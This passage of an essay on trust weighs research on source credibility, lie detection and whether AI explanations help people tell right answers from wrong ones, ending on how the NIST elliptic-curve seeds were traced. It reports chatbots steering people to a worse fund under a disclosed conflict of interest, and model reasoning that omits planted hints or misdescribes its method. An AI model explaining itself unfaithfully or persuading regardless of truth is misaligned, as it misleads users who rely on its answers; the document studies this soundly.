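Kumkale and colleagues studied who is most influenced by a source. They combined 53 data sets, covering about 4,500 people, in which researchers had attributed the same message to a credible and a less credible source and measured opinions at least twice. The numbers below are the credible source's advantage in standard deviations.

| Readers | Just after the message | About two weeks later, on average |
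|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An advantage of 0.75 means that the average reader who saw the trusted name was more persuaded than about 77% of those who saw the distrusted one. At 0.24, that falls to about 59%.

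The best-known theories of persuasion held that people rely on the source when they are unable or unwilling to think about the message. Kumkale and colleagues found this only among people who had no opinion yet. Among people who already had one, the source's influence did not reliably depend on how much they knew about the subject or how important it was to them.

The top row fits the evidence-first view. A novice who can hardly tell a good argument from a bad one should be guided mostly by who is speaking, and novices without an opinion come closest to doing this. The third row fits less well, because people who know little but already have an opinion take much less notice of the source. Raz and Huemer both warned about hearers like these, who give their own impressions too much weight. Some of them may have good reason to resist, though, if they got their opinion from a better source.

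These comparisons have limits. The researchers inferred from a message's topic whether people had an opinion on it, assuming that they had one about gun control and none about an invented product. Those topics also differ in other ways. The researchers included only experiments in which participants had noticed that one source was more credible than the other, so the results show how people respond to a difference in credibility once they notice it, but not how often they would notice it unaided.

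People also consider more than the source. In *Factors Associated With Information Credibility Perceptions*, Ou and Ho (2024) combined 85 studies of twelve possible influences on whether information seems credible, and they single out message quality alongside source credibility. On social media, the source may be losing influence. In *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of experiments, the effect of credibility cues shrinks by about 0.02 standard deviations for each later year of publication. Users may have become more suspicious, or researchers may have become more careful and stopped overestimating the effect.

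Changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they do, so *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, separates the effect of credible sources on behaviour from their effect on attitudes. In a field experiment reported in *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?*, researchers put up notices in university residences encouraging students to take the stairs. Some notices cited the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a doctor, while others cited Facebook and a student. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, the notices citing more credible sources were no more effective.

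They suggest that residents may have trusted every notice because the residence office had allowed it, or may never have registered whom it cited. Both explanations seem likely. Someone waiting for a lift has little reason to read the small print, and advice to take the stairs is plausible whoever gives it.

### Vigilant or gullible

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people are equipped to protect themselves from misinformation. They reasoned from evolution that people will keep listening to others only if they benefit overall. If people believed everything, liars would exploit them until they were better off ignoring speech. Since people still talk and listen, they must have some way to filter what they hear. The researchers think this includes checking both the speaker and the content, mostly without effort, much as pedestrians in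 a crowd watch where others are going. They consider vigilance compatible with trust, but the opposite of blind trust.

The argument makes it likely that people have some defence, but it doesn't show how well or where that defence works. People evolved among neighbours they would meet again and could punish for lying. A defence that suited those conditions might fail against an anonymous website. Some of the protection may have come from the threat of punishment, because speakers who expect to be caught have less reason to lie.

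Experiments with children provide more direct evidence. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had children watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the person who had been right. Three-year-olds did not, though they did prefer a speaker who seemed to know the names to one who admitted ignorance. By age four, then, children can use a short track record, which Goldman thought was perhaps the novice's best evidence. This fits Fricker's guess that simple trust is a stage small children go through.

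The main evidence on the other side is that people are bad at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from almost 25,000 people who had judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies, but also called 39% of true statements lies. A hunch that someone is lying is therefore only 1.2 times as likely when the person is lying as when they are telling the truth (a likelihood ratio of 47/39). If one statement in ten is a lie, such a hunch should raise your suspicion from 10% to about 12%.

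This finding is compatible with Koenig and Harris's, because the children knew the answers to the first questions, while the adults usually had only a stranger's face, voice and words to judge by. Outside the laboratory, people catch liars in other ways. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students about a lie they had uncovered. Most had found out from other people or from physical evidence, often much later, and very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Michaelian's argument is therefore a weak objection to checking a speaker's record.

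Repetition is a more serious problem for the evidence-first view, because it can distort the record itself. Psychologists have long known that people find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which sources who repeated a statement also came to seem more credible.

A source who repeats herself gives no new evidence, so hearing her claim again should not change what you believe. It may do so anyway, through the same reasoning that Ruth and Omar applied correctly. Suppose you think a source is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing, and you have no view on her claim. If repetition alone makes the claim feel 60% likely, and you then judge her by how plausible it is, you will raise your estimate of the chance that she is always right from 50% to 55%. You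 will then be readier to believe whatever she says next, even though her track record has not changed.

It isn't clear how long such effects last. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* collects 361 measurements of how repetition affects belief, about three quarters of them taken within a day of the first exposure. Only 41 were taken more than a week later. Advertisers and political campaigns work over months, so tests after long delays are the most relevant, but researchers have run few of them.

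On balance, Sperber and Mercier seem right that people respond to evidence about speakers when they have it and can recognise it. But people are poor at judging from manner alone whether a speaker is unreliable, and they can mistake familiarity for reliability.

### Teaching people to check

If people judge sources badly because they lack a good method, it should be possible to teach them one. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on four ways of teaching people to judge sources. Some courses taught students to treat documents as historians do, by asking who wrote them and why. Some taught them to compare several documents, and others to pay attention to information about a source. The fourth method was lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to see what others say about it.

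Training improved people's judgement of sources by 0.42 standard deviations on average, putting the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effect. But results varied so widely that the effect in a similar new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. On those figures, roughly one course in seven would have no benefit or do harm.

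For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where an official-looking logo or web address could mislead them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to look up the organisation behind the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

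A fraudulent site can easily get a respectable-looking logo, but it can much less easily control what newspapers, universities and critics have written about it. A patient who finds a website recommending seaweed for an underactive thyroid would learn more by spending two minutes looking up who owns the site than by spending ten minutes studying its diagrams.

Lateral reading requires some idea of whose opinion to look for. Levy would point out that a reader who trusts a rival set of institutions will open a new tab and consult those. Several critical articles may also repeat the same complaint. The method therefore works better for exposing an unknown seaweed seller than for settling a long dispute in which each side has its own experts and newspapers.

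Tests of training in judging websites need to include good sites as well as bad ones, because a course that taught people to distrust every website would raise their scores on a test with only bad ones.

### Advice from people and from AI

In investment experiments, researchers can compare which adviser people say they want with how closely they follow advice. They often measure the latter as the "weight of advice". If you meant to invest £40, an adviser recommends £80 and you end up investing £60, you have moved halfway to the recommendation, so the advice has a weight of 0.5.

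In November 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants preferred a human adviser to an AI system, but AI advice moved their investment decisions about as much as human advice did. Two earlier studies at the same university show how such an experiment can work. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one study and 578 in the other which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for real rewards over 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from either a human or an AI system. Musso explains in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that the question about preference came first because many people dislike taking advice from algorithms, but it was unclear whether this affects how much of the advice they use.

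In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most chose the professional when they could pick between the two.

Not every study agrees. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who changed their expectations about returns less when a financial analyst's forecast incorporated AI, because they found such forecasts less credible. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making. The studies may disagree partly because the researchers varied different things. An analyst who uses AI may seem to have handed over part of her job, whereas people who consult ChatGPT judge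 the recommendation by itself. People have also had more practice with AI since 2024, and Stradi and Verdickt found that those who understood it better responded more to its forecasts.

Following AI and human advice equally is sensible if both are equally good, whatever people say they prefer. To test whether people weigh advice well, researchers need to vary its quality. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by offering people two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. People would have done slightly worse with a chatbot that promoted each fund half the time than with no chatbot.

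Some participants saw the chatbot presented as a bank's service, with a disclosure that the bank had an interest in their choice. This did not reduce the chatbot's influence, even though participants could also have checked the choice for themselves. Hume, Fricker and Goldman all count a speaker's interest in being believed as a reason for caution, and it is one of the few warning signs people can use without knowing the subject. Human advisers who earned money by steering people towards a fund also succeeded, but significantly less often than the chatbot.

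The result is evidence against the idea that people who notice little in a speaker's manner will at least notice who stands to gain. But one experiment with virtual funds can't establish that people always ignore conflicts of interest. Participants may have thought a bank was unlikely to recommend a plainly bad fund, or may not have cared enough about the money to compare the funds.

### Which rule people could live by

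The evidence favors the view that people start by trusting sources. Readers treat an unnamed source much like a trusted one, and most need a prompt before they become suspicious. But default trust is safe only if people act on the warnings they meet, and the investors did not act on a disclosed interest.

The evidence favours limiting the evidence-first rule to decisions that matter, with people looking up a source's record before they rely on it. Four-year-olds can use a record when they have one, and adults can learn to find one online. Nobody could check the source of every statement they hear, and the rule would not protect anyone who checked a source once and then forgot which claims came from it. The thyroid patient should look up the seaweed seller before she stops her tablets, but she needn't investigate a neighbour who tells her when the pharmacy closes.

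This conclusion is tentative, because most of the experiments measured how much people were persuaded, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Hovland and Weiss put Oppenheimer's name on an article that said a practical atomic submarine could be built and on another that said it could not. The United States launched one in 1954. Students who trusted the name were right or wrong depending on which booklet they received, so their accuracy did not show how well they judged sources.

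A better test would give two groups the same statements, half of them true, from sources whose past accuracy anyone could look up. One group would believe each statement unless something seemed wrong, and the other would believe it only after finding a reason to trust the source. The researchers would record how many true statements each group accepted, how many false ones it rejected and how long it took, then repeat the measurements a month later. If the first group rejected nearly as many false statements as the second and accepted more true ones, default trust would be the better rule for ordinary people. If it rejected few false statements, even when the sources had poor records or something to sell, the stricter rule would be worth the extra time.

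## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

The argument-first view assumes that people can tell good reasons from bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers, some with explanations and some without, and recording which ones they accept.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation helps someone judge an answer only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with convincing explanations. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives a convincing explanation with 90% of its right answers (720) and 85% of its wrong ones (170). Hearing a convincing explanation should then raise someone's confidence in an answer only from 80% to about 81%, because 720 of the 890 convincing explanations come with right answers. The likelihood ratio is 90/85, meaning that a right answer is only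 about 1.06 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing explanation.

| Convincing explanation with right answers | Convincing explanation with wrong answers | Chance the answer is right after a convincing explanation | Chance after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| 90% | 45% | 89% | 42% |
| 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% |

Making explanations more convincing does not make them more useful. If developers taught a system to write explanations that convinced people 99% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong, the explanations would not help people tell which answers were right. People would be better off with a clumsier system whose explanations failed to convince them whenever its answers were wrong.

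Higher scores don't show that an explanation has helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If a system is usually right, people can score higher just by accepting more of its answers, without getting better at spotting its errors.

### What people find satisfying

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble imagining another person's point of view. A circular one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which restates the finding. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues asked people to rate explanations like these. They added an irrelevant remark to some of the explanations, for example that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe. Novices rated the circular explanations higher with the remark than without it, but neuroscientists did not.

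Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments, with 13,088 participants, on whether irrelevant neuroscience raises people's ratings of explanations. On average, it raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, which puts the average explanation with neuroscience above about 60% of those without it. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. There were also signs that researchers had left some weak results unpublished, so the true average may be smaller.

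The effect also depended on what the researchers asked. It was 0.28 when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it, but only 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with its conclusion.

The original effect might have come partly from length, because the explanations with neuroscience were longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore wrote long and short versions of each kind. On a scale from −3 to +3, neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34. Greater length separately raised it from 0.12 to 0.34, although the extra words added nothing of value. A simple mention of the brain raised ratings as much as jargon did.

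The quality of the explanation mattered more than either, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and circular ones −0.13. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one directly, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. So people can recognise a circular explanation, but an irrelevant detail can make them miss it. Neuroscience may not be unusual in this. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people also preferred explanations that listed more causes, or that merely named the phenomenon.

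Adding a picture of a brain to an article seems to do little, if anything, to make people agree with it. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people agreed more with a news article about using brain scans to detect lies when a picture of a brain appeared beside it. But when Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people and pooled their results with the original ones, the picture raised agreement by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and the true effect could be zero. They also repeated the experiment on written neuroscience five times, and found that the added text raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The picture may have added little because the article already discussed brain scans.

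Knowledge of the field gives some protection. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 430 people in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. People at every level rated good explanations above bad ones, but by a surprisingly small margin. The same researchers had also run a classroom version with 887 biology and biochemistry students, using a single example. These students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, above the same explanation with neuroscience.

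In Weisberg's experiments, the finding being explained was real, and people judged only the explanation. A patient or chatbot user has a harder task, because she has to use the explanation to decide whether the answer is true.

### Theta and its explanations

Early research on AI explanations gave mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the decisions that people and the system made together. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI if they made the answer easy to check. Both groups studied more specialised systems than today's chatbots.

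In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

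The last two columns of the table show estimates of how many questions people would get right if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and they kept agreeing with it at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Score if Theta is right 50% of the time | Score if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
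| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the top row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. We learn more about explanations from the differences between the rows than from the percentages in any one row.

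An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. This difference suggests that explanations helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones, but it may be due to chance, or agreement with wrong answers may have had less room to rise. Explanations also made people more confident in their answers, whether the answer being explained was right or wrong.

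The participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, come closer to the test described above. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, participants rated its right and wrong answers as almost equally well justified, with averages of 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

This was partly by design, because the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend. They report that it wrote similar text when they just asked the question. Even so, a system that chooses its own answer might argue for a wrong one less well than a system told to defend it.

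The estimated scores show why an explanation can look more helpful than it is. If Theta were right 90% of the time, explanations alone would raise people's scores by more than nine points, mostly because people would accept more of its answers, but people would also catch fewer of its mistakes. A system's owner might accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one for someone whose health depended on catching the rare mistake.

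Sources had a different effect from explanations, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones. Yet people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources an AI system cites.

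Some of Theta's mistakes were visible in its explanations. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of the continent as about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. The contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but they still accepted it 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With only three such explanations, some of the difference may be due to the particular questions.

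### People who cannot solve the problem

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions came with explanations, and few participants knew the subjects well enough to judge the answers themselves.

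Participants rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models computed for their answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

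Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which matches what Weisberg and colleagues found about length. This effect may also help explain why chatbots give long answers, since developers adjust models towards responses people prefer, and Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People paid attention to these words. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's computed confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this wording helped them more than a longer explanation did.

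Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 125 people who had finished high school mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Such people know enough to follow an explanation but can seldom solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

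One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read an explanation that another model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. With the one-sided explanation, acceptance rose to 74% for right answers and 58% for wrong ones. Those who read both sides accepted more right answers (68%) and fewer wrong ones (47%) than people who saw no explanation.

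Palod and colleagues call the reasoning traces persuasive but not informative, though their figures are more favourable. People who saw the traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. People who saw no explanation accepted far fewer of the right answers and at least as many of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was also highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points, so the study is too small to rank the kinds of explanation.

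The study comes close to measuring how often people find explanations convincing when the answer is right compared with when it is wrong. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. The published figures imply that they found the one-sided explanation helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, finding such an explanation helpful would leave the chance that the answer is right at about 80%. For the reasoning traces, the figures were about 62% and 51%, which would raise the chance to 83%. Finding an explanation helpful is not quite the same as finding it convincing, but for both kinds of explanation, a helpful rating was weak evidence that the answer was right.

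### When the evidence is on the screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that explanations did not reliably increase over-reliance on an AI system. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had relied on.

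Across all groups, people accepted the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. People who read an explanation of the verdict accepted slightly more wrong verdicts than those who read none, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

| Study and kind of explanation | Right answers accepted, without and with it | Wrong answers accepted, without and with it | Ratio, without and with it |
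|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, explanation of the answer | 67%, 78% | 78%, 83% | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided | 60%, 74% | 54%, 58% | 1.1, 1.3 |
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 60%, 75% | 54%, 54% | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Palod and colleagues, both sides | 60%, 68% | 54%, 47% | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | 73%, 76% | 36%, 39% | 2.1, 1.9 |
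| Warren and colleagues, explanation of uncertainty | 73%, 71% | 36%, 32% | 2.1, 2.2 |

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, whether or not they saw an explanation. The ratio was below 1.5 in every other experiment. The most likely reason for the higher ratio is that people could check the verdicts against documents, and did. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

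Kim and colleagues' participants could check Theta's answers too, but they had to follow a link to another website and find the relevant passage. Warren and colleagues put the text one click away on the same page. This small difference in effort probably explains much of the difference in behaviour, which fits Vasconcelos's finding about checks that take little effort. Participants in the other two experiments could check only the explanation itself.

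Participants also had different choices. Someone who distrusted Theta had to give the opposite answer to a question she knew little about, whereas someone who distrusted Warren and colleagues' system could choose to do more research, which is much easier when in doubt. Having that option would lower acceptance of wrong verdicts even among people who had no idea which verdict was right, though it would lower acceptance of right ones too.

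In Warren and colleagues' experiment, even the people without explanations saw how certain the system was, and people in all groups used its verdict more often when its certainty was high. An explanation therefore had less to add than it did for people who saw only Theta's one-sentence answer.

Explanations did change how people worked. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that read explanations. People seem to have used the explanation as a summary and returned to the documents when it looked wrong. This did no measurable harm here, but it could do more harm when an explanation misrepresents the documents in a way that only someone who had read them would notice.

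The documents did not identify their sources, although the researchers told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some people tried to guess where a document came from, and some took statistics as a sign that it was respectable. A convincing document can therefore mislead people, just as a convincing explanation can, if they have no other way to judge it.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

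So far, an explanation has meant reasons to believe an answer is true. People also want to know how a system reached its answer, which requires a faithful explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks coherent to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them do what they want to do. An explanation can have any one of these without the others. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its explanation was plausible, and useful to anyone checking the sum, but it was unfaithful because Claude had not added the numbers that way.

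Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose they add a hint to a multiple-choice question saying that an expert favours option C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *Lie to Me (2026)* tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

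These figures depend on how the researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Their two methods gave 81.0% and 71.9% for one model, and 84.9% and 94.7% for another. The test also covers only the hint the researchers planted, and a model might mention it but leave out something else that mattered just as much.

When a model admits that it followed a hint, readers have good reason to be cautious about its answer, but the absence of an admission is only weakly reassuring. Suppose a model works out 80 of its 100 answers properly and gets 72 of those right, but follows a hint for the other 20 and gets only 10 right. If it admits to following 70% of the hints, a reader who rejects those 14 answers avoids seven of the model's 18 mistakes. Of the remaining 86 answers, 87% are right, compared with 82% of all 100.

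An unfaithful explanation does little harm if the reader can check the reasons herself. For example, 36 plus 59 is 95 however Claude added them. If she can't check the reasons, she has to judge the system instead, and an unfaithful explanation hides how it reached its answer, which is what she most needs to know. The thyroid patient would trust her doctor less if she knew he had guessed from her face, even if the blood result he quoted afterwards was real.

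Many people assume that explanations are faithful. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine believed its responses described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step arithmetic was especially likely to give this impression. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated the one-sided explanation most helpful for understanding how the AI system reached its answer. They found it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote that explanation after the system had answered, so it could not have been a record of how the system reached its answer. The trace did come from the system itself, but it was long and hard to read, which may be why people rated it lower.

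*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that visible reasoning invites people to defer to a machine. A phrase such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" sounds like a person thinking. Chatbots often show a summary of such text, or only a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". According to the paper, this makes the system seem able to weigh evidence and reach a judgement. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do. Seeming to think is not enough, since people see each other as thinking beings and still ignore much of each other's advice.

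Lack and colleagues argue this but do not test it experimentally. They also say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their argument. People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, even though nearly half of those were wrong. Across all the answers, however, the traces did not make people accept more of the wrong ones.

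Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking AI systems to explain their answers. That seems too strong. If Theta had given no reasons, nobody could have noticed that its own population figures contradicted its answer. A warning that the reasoning may not show how the system actually reached its answer would deal with the misunderstanding and still let people look for mistakes.

### What the argument-first view can keep

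Yudkowsky claims that a good argument screens off the authority of the person who makes it, but this applies to people who can judge how good the argument is. Theta's readers could not, since they rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally. Their impression of an explanation should therefore hardly have changed their belief in the answer. They would have done better to ask how often Theta was right, as the evidence-first view recommends.

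A defender of the argument-first view can reply that it applies only to people who understand the argument. Readers would then need a way to tell whether they understand it, and the experiments suggest that they can't rely on feeling that they do. Theta's explanations made people more confident in wrong answers, and longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident without improving their judgement.

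The mistake about Brazil is a bigger problem for the view, because readers did not need any expertise to find it. Yudkowsky said that algebra trumps authority, and the only algebra needed here was to notice that 213 is about half of 430. Some readers did, but most people who saw a self-contradictory explanation still accepted the answer, perhaps because they read quickly or had little reason to care.

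The evidence supports the view better where people had something to check and could easily check it, as Warren and colleagues' participants could. The two-sided explanations may have worked for a similar reason. Readers who see only the case for an answer have to think of the objections themselves, which novices often can't do. Seeing both sides lets readers at least ask whether the objections have been met, though this advantage still needs a larger test.

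So the best explanations are those that would be hard to give for a wrong answer. The thyroid patient will learn little by asking her doctor to explain at greater length how the gland works, because he could say the same to any tired patient. She would learn more by asking to see her hormone level on the lab report, next to the normal range, and by asking what else could cause that result and why he has ruled it out. A doctor who had only guessed from her face would find those questions much harder to answer.

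## Whether showing where a claim came from helps

The laboratory sheet that the thyroid patient asks to see lists her name, the time a nurse took her blood and the number the laboratory gave the sample. If these match, the result is hers. But the sheet doesn't show whether the laboratory's machine was working properly that morning.

Provenance helps by ruling out particular ways a claim could be wrong. It can show who made the claim, what it rests on and whether two reports share a source. It can't show that the claim is true, because an honest and correctly identified source can still be mistaken.

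### The seeds of the elliptic curves

When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key could have produced but that anyone can verify. Many signatures rely on elliptic curves, which are equations with a few fixed numbers. If those numbers are well chosen, nobody can work out the secret key in a reasonable time.

In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, published a set of curves for general use. The designers had produced one of the numbers in each curve by putting an arbitrary starting value, called a seed, through a hash function. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can pick a seed to get a particular curve, though anyone can try many seeds and see what comes out. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting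 them, had supplied the seeds without explanation.

This worried some people. If the NSA had known of a weakness in a few curves that nobody else had discovered, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, giving itself a backdoor. The suspicion was plausible. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency did put a backdoor in another cryptographic tool, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

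For years the best account of where the seeds came from was testimony. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had reportedly made them in 1997 by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but neither he nor his colleague Bob Reiter, who had written the code, could later remember the exact words. In 2023, after Solinas had died, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing phrases. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) gives the sum as $12,288, or three times that if the winners donated it to a nonprofit.

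In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, not to phrases. Valsorda (2026) describes the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. A program started the generator with the computer's clock time in seconds and read off 20 bytes at a time. It tried each 20-byte string as a seed and discarded those whose curves failed the standard's tests. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd string generated from a clock reading on 16 August 1997.

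Valsorda wrote his own version of the program, and it produced the published seeds. All the published seeds in his list appeared within the first 7,026 strings for each second. With about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, that makes about 440 billion strings, out of more than 10^48 possible 20-byte strings. A seed from some other origin would have had less than one chance in a trillion trillion trillion of appearing among them, so coincidence can't explain the match.

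Anthropic benefits from news of what its model can do, and Valsorda says he offered the reward partly because speculation was harming confidence in sound systems. Goldman's novice would count both interests as reasons for caution. They hardly matter here, because anyone who can run a short program can repeat the result without relying on Anthropic or Valsorda.

The discovery also rules out a specific way of rigging the curves. Two cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, had described a technique that used 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, which means having about 2⁷⁰ seeds (a thousand billion billion) to choose from. Valsorda calculates how much freedom the NSA would have had if it had picked its clock readings on purpose. He allows it any second in the two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates after that:

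63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

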